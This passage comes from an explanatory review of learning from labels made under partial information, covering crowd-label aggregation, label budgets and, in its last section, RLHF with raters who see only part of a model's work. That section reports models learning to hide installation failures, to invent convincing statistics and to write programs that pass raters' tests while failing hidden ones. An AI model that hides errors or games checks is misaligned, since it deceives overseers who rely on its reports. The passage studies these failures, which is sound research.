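A moderation team might easily break it. Suppose the team attaches the thread only to posts that users have reported, and that 80% of reported posts are offensive, compared with 40% of all posts. Raters who see the thread catch 90% of offensive posts and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. When a rater calls a reported post harmless, a model that starts from 40% puts the probability that it is offensive at

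(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 7%

Starting from the correct 80% gives 30%. The team could fix this by recording whether users had reported each post and giving that to the classifier as a feature. But if each post is labeled under only one condition, no post has labels from three conditions, so Kruskal's theorem still can't be used.

### How much the starting probabilities matter

The earlier example, where the label was "neutral" from the tweet alone and "Trump" with the party shown, started from a 10% probability that the user was neutral. The table repeats the calculation with the same labels and matrices but different starting probabilities.

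| Starting probabilities (Trump, neutral, Clinton) | Trump | Neutral | Clinton |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.495, 0.01, 0.495 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The labels slightly favour "neutral", but the starting probabilities decide the outcome. Joseph and colleagues used those in the last row for ConStance because they found far fewer neutral users when they studied full timelines than the crowdworkers' labels suggested. With those probabilities and these matrices, a user would need "neutral" labels from five conditions, each as informative as the bare tweet, for "neutral" to become the most probable answer, and the experiment had only six conditions.

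It is unclear which users the starting probabilities were tuned on. ConStance's appendix says they were tuned "on the test set", but the same appendix and a footnote in the main paper describe tuning on a development set of 250 other users. If "test set" means the 318 users on whom the classifiers were compared, ConStance's reported lead is too large. The phrase may just be a slip. Everyone in the development set was a registered Democrat or Republican, and tuning on such people would lead to a very low share of neutrals.

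Joseph and colleagues also helped the classifiers trained on majority labels by weighting their training data to match the proportions of true labels among the 318 users, which they call cheating. The reduced versions of ConStance used starting probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, which worked better for them. The two-point gain in F1 from adding the conditions is therefore a difference between models with different starting probabilities as well as different structures.

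The simulations tested whether the algorithm finds the right matrices in artificial data that fits the model, so they can't show whether real labels fit it. The algorithm recovered the conditions' matrices well but some raters' matrices poorly. For the raters' matrices, Joseph and colleagues suggest assuming that each rater is a blend of a few typical styles, which would leave fewer numbers to estimate.

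### Models that allow for shared mistakes

Newer models drop the assumption of independence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, combine yes-or-no votes from several language models that judge the same item. Let *J*<sub>*j*</sub> be 1 if judge *j* votes yes and 0 otherwise. For an item with true label *y*, the probability of a set of votes is

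P(votes | *y*) ∝ exp(Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *h*<sub>*j*</sub> *J*<sub>*j*</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*<*k*</sub> *W*<sub>*jk*</sub> *J*<sub>*j*</sub> *J*<sub>*k*</sub>)

The number *h*<sub>*j*</sub> sets how readily judge *j* votes yes. A positive *W*<sub>*jk*</sub> makes judges *j* and *k* vote yes together more often than they would if they voted independently. In the fullest version, both *h*<sub>*j*</sub> and *W*<sub>*jk*</sub> depend on the true label, while a simpler version uses the same *W*<sub>*jk*</sub> for both true labels.

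The experiments used six language models on three tasks: judging whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is accurate. The models that combined the votes learned without seeing the true labels. The table gives the share of test items that each method labelled correctly.

| Task | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same *W* for both true labels | Different *W* for each |
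|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges doesn't always help a method that assumes independence. In one of their cases, every judge is right more often than not, but on a fixed share of items most of them tend to give the same wrong label. The method treats this agreement as decisive and mislabels those items no matter how many judges there are.

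Allowing for shared mistakes adds unknowns. With three judges, the fullest version has 13 unknowns but only seven free frequencies, so three conditions, which are just enough when mistakes are independent, are no longer enough. With six judges, it has 43 unknowns and 63 free frequencies. A project with yes-or-no labels could use six information conditions instead of six judges, but it would probably need more items than the stance experiment had. The language-model experiments used 1,000 to 3,000 items to fit the full set of judges.

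*Common Confusions*, the 2020 model with shared and private confusion matrices, also lets mistakes depend on the item. There was good reason to expect shared mistakes, since 61% of raters had confused "street" with "inside city" in a set of outdoor photographs, and 64% had confused metal with rock in a set of music clips.

Classifiers trained with the method in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* labelled 87.1% of test photographs correctly, compared with 79.8% for majority labels and 85.3% for the best of seven other methods. For music, the figures were 84.1%, 72.5% and 81.9%. But the data may not determine which mistakes are shared and which are private, so the training includes a term that pushes apart the matrices for shared and private mistakes. Without this term, accuracy fell by 1.4 points for photographs and 1.9 for music, so some of the benefit comes from an assumption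 about how different the matrices should be.

### Collecting data that can test the assumptions

A project can test many of these assumptions if it plans the tests before labelling starts. The labelling software should assign information conditions at random and store the condition with every label. At least some items should be labelled under three or more conditions, preferably by a different rater each time so that nobody remembers an item from an earlier screen.

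Some items also need two labels under the same condition, to measure how much raters disagree anyway. Suppose the project has 500 pairs of labels from different conditions, of which 25% disagree, and 500 pairs from the same condition, of which 15% disagree. If every pair is for a different item, the standard error of the 10-point gap is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 500 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 500) = 0.025

The gap is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 pairs of each kind, the same gap would be less than two standard errors, which isn't enough to be confident that the condition mattered.

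Repeated labels also let ConStance separate raters' mistakes from the effects of conditions. If each item has one label per condition, the formula contains the two matrices only as a product. With such data, if every rater ticked "neutral" at random one time in ten, the model could attribute these mistakes to either the raters or the conditions and fit the data equally well. When several raters label an item under the same condition, their disagreements reveal the random mistakes.

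Neither step tests whether conditions share mistakes. Testing this requires full-information labels for a random sample of items, which can also help train the model. Suppose the sample includes 100 Trump supporters, and raters label 35 of them "neutral" when shown only the tweet and 35 when also shown the profile. If the mistakes were independent, about 12 users would be mislabeled in both conditions. If 30 were, the conditions would clearly share mistakes. The sample can also test the model's confidence. Out of 200 labels to which the model assigns a 98.5% probability, about three should be wrong if that confidence is accurate, while 40 wrong would match the example in which the conditions share every mistake.

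A sample of disputed items can't reveal mistakes that every condition shares, because those mistakes produce no dispute. Joseph and colleagues reviewed 90 disputed tweets, so they would have missed tweets that misled everyone. To save effort, they did not make full-information labels for all 562 tweets. Without such labels, a project with four or more conditions can still check whether pairs of conditions agree more often than the fitted model predicts. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend this kind of test.

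Outsiders can seldom run these checks on published data. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025, which described 2,667 labelling tasks.

| What the paper reported | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| How it recruited raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
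| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Raters' training | 18.7% |

A language model extracted these details. On a test sample, its output agreed with the researchers' final labels about as well as the researchers had agreed with one another. The survey selected papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human labelling, so reporting may be worse in other papers. Reporting improved steadily until 2021 and more slowly after 2022. Papers that used raters to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that built datasets.

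The survey's main headings include recruitment, pay and quality control, but none covers what raters were shown. Released guidelines are the closest substitute, but readers don't have them for about two-thirds of the tasks.

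## What other ways are there to use the information condition in training?

ConStance uses its record of what raters saw to estimate one true label per item. A project can instead give that record to the model as an input, or use it only during training. It can also predict careful answers from quick ones, or use a few full-information labels to correct many cheap ones. The choice depends on which labels the project already has and how much more it costs to show raters everything. If the extra cost is small, labeling every item under one good condition is usually better.

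### Giving the condition to the model

A model *f*(*x*, *c*) can take both the item *x* and a code *c* for the condition, and learn P(*r* | *x*, *c*), the probability of each label *r* under that condition. It can then predict how raters would label an unlabelled post if they saw the thread.

This approach doesn't require a single true label, because the model only predicts what raters report. For the debate-night tweet, it can learn that raters mostly answer "neutral" without the profile and "Clinton" with it, and both predictions can be right. Someone still has to choose which condition the model should predict labels for.

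The code records what kind of information raters saw, but not its content. If the model is given a tweet's text but not its author's profile, its prediction for "profile shown" averages over the profiles of people who write similar tweets.

*That Label's Got Style* (Zepf, Petersen and colleagues, 2023) tested this design on 300 outlines of skin lesions in three styles: close outlines that an expert made with a semi-automatic tool, smoother ones from an algorithm, and rough polygons that specialists drew by hand. The styles reflect the tools rather than what the raters knew, but the method is the same. The table shows how well two kinds of model matched the close outlines. The score is the area that the predicted and expert outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together.

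| Training method | Probabilistic U-net | Stochastic segmentation network |
|---|---|---|
| All styles pooled | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Close outlines only | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| All styles, with the style as an input | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Even a rough polygon shows where a lesion is, which probably explains why the other styles helped once the model was given the style of each outline. The test used only 22 close outlines, so the exact differences in score are uncertain. On a larger set of cell images, the scores for close outlines were 0.89 when the styles were pooled, 0.85 when the model was trained on one style, and 0.92 when the style was an input.

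Other researchers use facts about the rater in the same way. The model in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) takes a description of the rater as input, and without one it predicts the average over all raters. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) gives the model both the rater's demographic group and the group the text is about.

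The training data must record the information condition for every label, and each condition should cover similar items. If raters see threads only for group G, as in the earlier example, the model's predictions for group H depend on the assumption that threads matter as much there. If raters see threads for a random half of each group, the model can learn the effect in both.

If nobody collected labels under a condition, a model's predictions for it are guesses. Suppose raters call 30% of posts offensive when they see them alone, 20% when they also see the thread, and 22% when they also see the author's profile. A model that adds the two reductions predicts 12% for raters who see both. But if the thread and the profile both reveal that the people talking are friends, the right figure may be close to 20%. Without labels from raters who saw both, there is no way to tell which figure is correct.

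This method suits questions of opinion and projects that need predictions under more than one condition. Such projects can check their predictions on items labelled under each condition. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026) describes a dataset of such items, in which one panel rated sentences alone and another rated the same sentences in full context.

### Using the condition only during training

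*Privileged information* is information that a model has in training but not in use. Which rater gave a label is a common example, because a new photograph has no rater. Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer and Marginalize*, train a network with such facts, *a*, and then average over them:

P(*r* | *x*) = ∫ P(*r* | *x*, *a*) P(*a* | *x*) d*a*

This is the same average that a model learns from pooled labels, with an integral in place of the sum. With unlimited data, the method would therefore give the same predictions as a model that ignores *a*.

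Telling a network who gave each label can help when data is limited. Suppose one lazy rater labels photographs at random. Without the rater's identity, the network may learn false patterns in the photographs to fit those labels. With it, the network can learn that this rater's labels are unrelated to the photographs.

Collier and colleagues use a network with two outputs and a shared part that turns the photograph into features. One output receives the features and the privileged information, while the other receives only the features. Only the first output's errors change the shared part, so the lazy rater does less damage to the features that the second output uses. After training, the network uses only the second output, so it takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

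They tested it on photographs labelled by people, where the privileged information was the rater's identity, speed and experience; on photographs labelled by other AI models, where it was the model's identity and confidence; and on news comments, where it was the identity groups that a comment mentioned. They also tried self-distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the first without any privileged information.

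| Test accuracy | Ordinary training | Privileged information | Self-distillation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, labels from people | 67.0% | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| Photographs, labels from AI models | 71.7% | 72.5% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| News comments | 97.8% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

Privileged information helped in all three tests, but for photographs self-distillation alone helped just as much. Combining the two worked better than either.

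The benefit also depends on which facts are supplied and how they are recorded. In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) deliberately chose wrong labels where they could. With facts recorded for every label, the two-output network raised accuracy from 55.0% to 64.9%. On another dataset, which recorded raters' identities and speed only as averages over batches, accuracy stayed at about 80.5%. When they supplied the label itself as privileged information, accuracy on the two datasets fell to 38.3% and 48.9%, because the first output could copy the label without learning anything from the photograph. An AI's suggested label could cause a similar problem if raters nearly always accept it.

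Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that most raters make because they lack information. If 70% of labels come from raters who didn't see the thread, those labels still get 70% of the weight. A project could give all the weight to the "thread shown" condition, but that is the same as giving the model the condition as an input and asking for its prediction under that condition.

The method therefore suits projects whose bad labels come from identifiable sources and follow no common pattern. *REALM* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It estimates each rater's expertise during fine-tuning, using only the labels and the raters' identities.

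### Predicting careful answers from quick ones

A person's first reaction is often a rough version of their considered judgement, and it costs much less to collect. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model could learn to predict considered judgements mostly from quick ones. Thinking time is the condition, and the model has to predict the answer a person gives after the longest time.

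Volunteers did two tasks. In the first, they judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as the weight of a blue whale and 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, then could revise it for another 60 seconds, and then for another 180. In the second, they judged whether politicians' statements were true, in stages of 30, 90 and 360 seconds. They could search the web during this task, so more time also meant more information. The two datasets contained 18,577 and 7,974 judgements.

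The researchers then removed most of the slow answers from the training data to simulate a project that could not afford them. The table shows the best overall method's mean squared error in predicting other slow answers.

| Training data | Quantities | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| All slow answers kept | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| 10% kept | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| 3% kept | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| No model, always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |

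With 3% of the slow answers, the method kept 60% of its advantage on quantities over a baseline that always predicts 50%. It kept about 70% on political statements, but its advantage there was very small to begin with.

Evans and colleagues blame their dataset. The quick and slow answers were too similar for the model to learn much about the effect of extra thinking. Differences in skill between people were hard to tell from chance, and the best two-thirds of participants may all have been equally good. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for a model to learn from their wording which ones were hard. The best method used other people's answers to the same question instead of its wording, so it could not make predictions about a question that nobody had answered.

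Today's language models could make much better use of the wording. But a simple model still had an error of 0.111 for quantities and 0.112 for political statements when the researchers gave it the correct answers, because people's careful answers are often wrong or unsure. The researchers recommend tasks in which each extra minute of work improves the answer a little, more answers per person, and responses that carry more information than a probability. The project's web page, Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, lists the data-collection app as discontinued.

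The approach should work best where quick reactions are plentiful and differ from careful judgements in predictable ways. For example, a video site has millions of clicks and likes but few judgements from people who have checked a lecture's facts.

### Correcting cheap labels with a few good ones

Suppose raters label 10,000 posts without seeing their threads and call 27% offensive. Careful raters then label a random sample of 500 of these posts with all the available information. In this sample, 28% of posts are offensive according to the original labels and 40% according to the new ones. The original rate is 12 points too low, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 posts is 27 + 12 = 39%.

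The corrected estimate is more precise than the sample's 40% alone. Suppose the cheap labels miss 13% of the sampled posts and wrongly flag 1%. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the 500 full labels alone. Without the cheap labels, the project would need about 900 full ones to be equally precise.

Unlike ConStance, this method makes no assumption about what errors the cheap labels contain, so it works even if every cheap rater makes the same mistakes. But the full-information label has to be what the project is meant to measure, and the sample has to be random. If the project relabelled only disputed posts, the 12 points would not apply to the rest.

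Statisticians use the same idea to combine a few trusted observations with many predictions from a machine-learning system, and call it prediction-powered inference. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write the correction for a single item as

corrected value = *g* + (*S* / π)(*y* − *g*)

Here *g* is the cheap label, *y* is the full one, π is the chance that the project relabels the item, and *S* is 1 if it does and 0 if not. With π = 0.05, a post whose label changes from 0 to 1 gets a value of 20, since it stands for 20 posts. Such values are useful only in averages and regressions. To train a classifier, a project can correct the training loss in the same way:

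average loss on all cheap labels + (average loss on the sample's full labels − average loss on the sample's cheap labels)

Wang and Li used language models as the cheap raters and estimated, for example, how hate speech differed between platforms. Across three models and three datasets, they compared using each model's probabilities with using only its most likely label. After correction, the probabilities gave 3% to 21% less error than the labels in all nine comparisons. A project with several cheap labels per item could likewise keep the share of raters who chose each label.

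When the language model's labels are poor, this correction can increase the error. For hate speech, two of the three models gave larger errors than the human labels alone, even when the correction used the models' probabilities. Wang and Li got better results by first training a small model on the sample to predict the human label from the language model's probabilities. With that step, all nine combinations gave smaller errors than the human labels alone.

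### Dividing a budget between cheap and full labels

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many items to relabel. Let *k* be the price of a cheap label divided by the price of a full one, *M* the share of items on which they differ, and *V* the variance of the full labels. For yes-or-no labels, the best share to relabel is

√(*k* *M* / (*V* − *M*))

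as long as *M* is below *V* / (1 + *k*). Above that, the project should relabel everything.

In the example, *M* is 0.14 and *V* is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If a cheap label costs a tenth as much as a full one, the project should relabel 37% of posts, which saves only 6% compared with getting the same precision from full labels alone. If a cheap label costs a hundredth as much, the project should relabel 12% of posts and saves 31%. The formula assumes that the project buys a cheap label for every item. In this example, buying only full labels is better if a cheap label costs more than about 13% of the full price.

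A project can save more by relabelling items more often when their cheap label is likely to be wrong, as with replies that make little sense without the thread. It must record each item's probability of being selected for relabelling and use that probability as π. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) also sets a separate probability for each item, chosen to minimise the variance of the final estimate.

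Cheap labels save less if they measure only part of what the project wants. *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (Xu, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compares detailed scores on several criteria with a single overall score, in a simplified linear model. If five criteria count equally towards the overall score and every score is equally noisy, the overall score is worth buying only if the detailed scores cost more than 25 times as much. Even a free overall score can save at most 20%. If the project doesn't know how the criteria combine and the model has 20 input features, the threshold rises to about 31 times and the maximum saving falls to 16%.

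These results are about estimating averages and linear models. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained a large language model with eight billion parameters first on cheap labels and then on good ones. They assumed that a good label costs $1 and a cheap one $0.10. With $64 or less, buying only cheap labels worked best. With $256 to $512, a mixture worked best, and at around $1,000 or more, the best choice was to spend nearly everything on good labels. At $257, the best mixture had nine cheap labels for every good one and gave 77% accuracy.

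More capable models may need so few good labels that adding cheap ones no longer helps. GPT-4o-mini scored 92% on a test of general knowledge after training on ten good labels. Mallen and Belrose's cheap labels came from a small language model. Human raters who are all missing the same thread may be a worse source of cheap labels, since a larger model can learn the mistakes they share.

Results from other tasks depend on how much the quicker labels leave out. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compares 1,497 human labels with 11,451 from a language model, which cost less than $0.70 in total. Classifiers trained on the human labels still scored 1.1 to 2.3 points higher on F1. In *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026), raters need 150 hours to carefully outline the objects in 100 pictures, but only 3.6 hours to scribble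 on them. In 109 hours, they can outline about 73 pictures or scribble on about 3,000, and the scribbles gave 18.5% better results.

### One condition for every item

The simplest option is to collect every label under the same information condition. The project then doesn't need to estimate a separate error rate for each condition, and the model can't learn a change in conditions as if it were a difference between items.

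The experiments above don't compare this option fairly with the others. Zepf and colleagues discarded about two thirds of the outlines to train their one-style models. This tests well whether to discard existing labels, but it doesn't test which labels to collect. ConStance also had more data than the models it was compared with. The version trained only on labels from raters who saw the previous political tweets had about a sixth as many labels. Joseph and colleagues didn't test having raters label six times as many tweets under that one condition.

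The time raters took did not differ significantly across the six conditions. Showing raters less information therefore saved no money, and a larger set of labels collected under the best condition might have worked as well as ConStance.

Collecting all labels under one information condition should work better than the alternatives when raters can get the information they need with little extra effort and the developers know what that information is. It is a poor choice if full information takes hours to gather, if the developers already have useful labels from other conditions, or if they want to learn how judgements change with information.

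Joseph and colleagues could not tell in advance which information condition would be best, and needed full-information labels to find out. A new project could make the same comparison in a small pilot, then collect the remaining labels under the condition that did best. It should still relabel a small random sample with full information to catch mistakes that the chosen condition causes.

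## What goes wrong when a model is fine-tuned on feedback from raters who see only part of its work?

Fine-tuning can teach a model to make its work look better than it is, because the model affects what raters see. Researchers have proved this for idealised raters and reproduced it in simulations of very simple tasks. The evidence from real people is weaker. In the main experiment, people misjudged a model's answers more often after the model was fine-tuned, but flaws in the training probably enlarged the effect.

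In RLHF, the model produces the answers that raters judge. If raters overlook some kind of mistake, answers that contain it get more reward than they should, and the model starts to produce more of them. By contrast, a classifier trained on raters' labels of tweets only inherits the raters' labeling errors, because the labels don't change the tweets.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that installs software by typing commands while the rater sees only a log of the results. The assistant can discard a command's error messages by adding a few characters to the command. If the log doesn't mention a program, the assistant may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and discarded the error message.

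### How raters judge work they can't see

A *partial view* is an information condition that leaves out something that matters to the judgement, such as a discarded error message. A view can also be partial in practice if the rater can't use some of the information on the screen. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone operator who receives the drone's laser measurements but can't interpret them.

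A rater who sees only part of the model's work has to guess at the rest. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater considers everything the model might have done to produce the visible part, gives each possibility a probability, and averages their values, weighted by probability. A *belief model* describes those probabilities.

Let *x* be everything the model did on a task, *v*(*x*) its real value to the rater, and *o* the part that the rater sees. If B(*x* | *o*) is the probability that the rater gives to *x* after seeing *o*, the work's apparent value is

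*a*(*o*) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> B(*x* | *o*) *v*(*x*)

The rater then chooses between two pieces of work according to the logistic formula introduced earlier, with apparent values as the scores. Given enough of these choices, a reward model learns the apparent values, apart from a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. Fine-tuning then optimises for the behaviour with the highest average apparent value, which need not be the one with the highest real value. The same applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model.

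The reward model may well have the information that the raters lack. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that in Lang and colleagues' standard case, the reward model's input includes everything the model did, while the rater sees only part of it. But the reward model learns to ignore what the raters couldn't see, as in the earlier example of comments labelled without their videos.

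### An installation that sometimes fails

Suppose a user asks a model to install a program, and installations succeed half the time. A success is worth 6. A failure is worth −1 if the model reports it and −3 if the model hides it. Doing nothing is worth 0 and leaves an empty log, just as a hidden failure does. When the log is empty, the rater assigns probability *p* to a hidden failure and so values the outcome at −3*p*.

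A model that tries to install the program and reports any failure is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5 on average, and that is also how it looks to the rater. A model that hides its failures is worth less:

real value: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1.5

apparent value: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−3*p*) = 3 − 1.5*p*

The feedback favours hiding whenever 3 − 1.5*p* is more than 2.5, which means whenever *p* is below 1/3.

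| What the model does | Real value | Apparent value if *p* = 0.2 | Apparent value if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports failures | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides failures | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.25 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

The success rate doesn't affect the threshold. Hiding is rewarded whenever the rater prefers an empty log to an error message, so trusting raters reward it most. In Lang and colleagues' version, a reported failure reduces the reward by 5 and hiding it reduces the reward by a further *r*, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + *r*). The more raters dislike hidden failures, the less suspicious they need to be for hiding to earn less than reporting.

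Training can make a rater's accurate belief wrong. For example, one empty log in five may have hidden a failure when the project collected its feedback. Once the model has learned to hide its failures, every empty log hides one, so *p* should be 1. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and real value would be equal on average if raters knew exactly how the model behaved and reasoned perfectly. Such raters would favour reporting when they gave new feedback, but raters who see only the logs may never find out that the model has changed.

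RLHF's penalty for moving away from the original model limits the damage, but a weak penalty can still let a rare fault become the model's normal behaviour. If the penalty has weight λ, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the original odds of a choice by e<sup>gain/λ</sup>. With *p* = 0.2, hiding a failure gains 2.7 − 2.5 = 0.2 over reporting it. Suppose the original model always attempts the installation and is set to hide failures in 1% of attempts. With λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and the share of attempts where it is set to hide failures becomes 7%. With λ = 0.025 and the same rater beliefs, the odds rise by a factor of about 3,000 and the share becomes 97%.

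### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can go wrong when it optimises apparent value. For both, they compare a policy (a way of behaving) with a better one, looking at how much the rater overestimates or underestimates each policy's work, averaged over many tasks.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it causes raters to overestimate its work more than the better policy does and also looks better to them. The model that hides failures meets this definition when *p* is 0.2. A hidden failure is worth −3, but the rater values it at −0.6, an overestimate of 2.4. This happens on half the tasks, so the average overestimate is 1.2, compared with zero for a model that reports its failures. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

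A policy shows *overjustification* if it is worth less than a better policy but causes less underestimation by raters. Suppose only one installation in ten succeeds and *p* is 0.5. The best policy is to do nothing, which is worth 0, but raters value it at −1.5. Trying and reporting the result is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.3, and raters value it correctly. They value hiding failures at −0.75. The feedback therefore favours installations that will probably fail, only because raters distrust an empty log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends all of a weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which keeps the adviser well informed but leaves no time to plan.

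Their main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that the same work always produces the same view, that raters compare apparent values by the logistic formula, and that the project has unlimited comparisons. Under these conditions, if the policy that looks best to raters looks better than every truly best policy, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with any truly best policy.

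The proof is short. For any policy, let *A* be its average apparent value, *V* its average real value, *O* the average overestimate and *U* the average underestimate. Then

*O* − *U* = *A* − *V*

For the model that hides failures, *A* − *V* = *O* − *U* becomes 1.2 − 0 = 2.7 − 1.5. A policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is worse has a higher *A* and a lower *V*. Its *A* − *V* is therefore larger, so its *O* − *U* must be larger too. This requires a higher *O*, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower *U*, which is overjustification.

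The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and it doesn't establish how often RLHF selects a worse policy or how much worse that policy is. In the first example, RLHF finds the best policy when *p* is above 1/3. Lang and colleagues also construct cases in which raters overestimate the policy that is in fact best, so a false impression doesn't always lead RLHF to a worse one.

Sometimes no set of choices by the raters would lead the model to the better method. Suppose two methods produce results that look the same to the rater, but the better method occasionally fails in a way the rater can see. If raters prefer the shared result to the visible failure, the model will learn to use the worse method, because it never fails visibly. If they prefer the visible failure, the model will learn to produce that failure.

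Real raters don't follow the formula exactly, and nobody forms beliefs about everything a complex system might have done. Lang and colleagues call their assumptions optimistic because real raters may cause worse problems than perfectly consistent ones.

They also ran simulations with artificial raters and tasks of only a few steps. In the installation task, the trained policy switched between reporting and hiding exactly where the algebra predicted. In a second task, the ordinary log recorded only errors, so it showed nothing when an installation succeeded. The model could also print a long log, which the rater disliked reading. It printed the long log when raters were sceptical, but when they were trusting, it skipped the installation and let them assume that it had succeeded. This switch matched the prediction in all but four settings. The simulations confirm the calculations, but they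 did not involve people or language models.

### Do beliefs about a model change people's preferences?

In the installation example, the rater's label depends on how much they trust the model. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's opinion of a system's abilities affects their preference labels. They argue that it should, because a short road along a cliff is the better route for a car that drives perfectly, but a car that makes mistakes should take a longer, safer one.

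Participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair had one video of faster driving and one of more cautious driving, all of it legal. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, a second had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had watched neither.

People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the probability that the one who had seen the crash was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the probability that they were less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no introductory video.

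Dandekar and colleagues started with 259 participants but kept only 146 after quality checks, and then balanced the groups at 46 each. They analysed only answers given with extreme confidence, so the result may not hold for hesitant raters, who are common in real projects. Participants' written comments about the car were more negative after the crash video, which suggests that the video changed their beliefs. But a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car.

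The experiment supports the idea that beliefs about a system affect preferences. But it hid nothing the car had done, so we can't infer from it how suspicious people would be of an empty log.

In simulations, agents usually learned better policies when raters had accurate beliefs about how often the agent made errors. Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with a cliff on one side, using simulated raters who assumed different rates of error by the agent. An agent that acted at random half the time scored −7.4 on average if the raters knew this and −8.5 if they assumed it made no errors. It was also less likely to walk close to the cliff if the raters knew. But when the agent acted at random only 10% of the time, it scored higher with raters who assumed no errors (3.1 against 1.5).

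### People judging a model before and after fine-tuning

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether fine-tuning makes a model's mistakes harder for people to detect. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve problems. The researchers already had the correct answers and a full set of tests for each program.

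The researchers recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers, and 10 computing and engineering students to judge the programs. Raters judging answers had the passage but only three minutes per question. Those judging programs had ten minutes per program, during which they could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and had raters judge outputs from before and after fine-tuning, without telling them which was which. No rater saw the same question twice.

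Wen and colleagues fine-tuned models of about seven billion parameters, using three sources of reward. For questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

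| Source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the outputs after fine-tuning, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after fine-tuning, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. With the second reward model, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random between the two options.

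Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the source of reward, made more mistakes after the model was fine-tuned. Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase, because raters used the full three minutes for questions both before and after fine-tuning, and spent slightly longer on the fine-tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

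After fine-tuning, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

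### Flaws in the training

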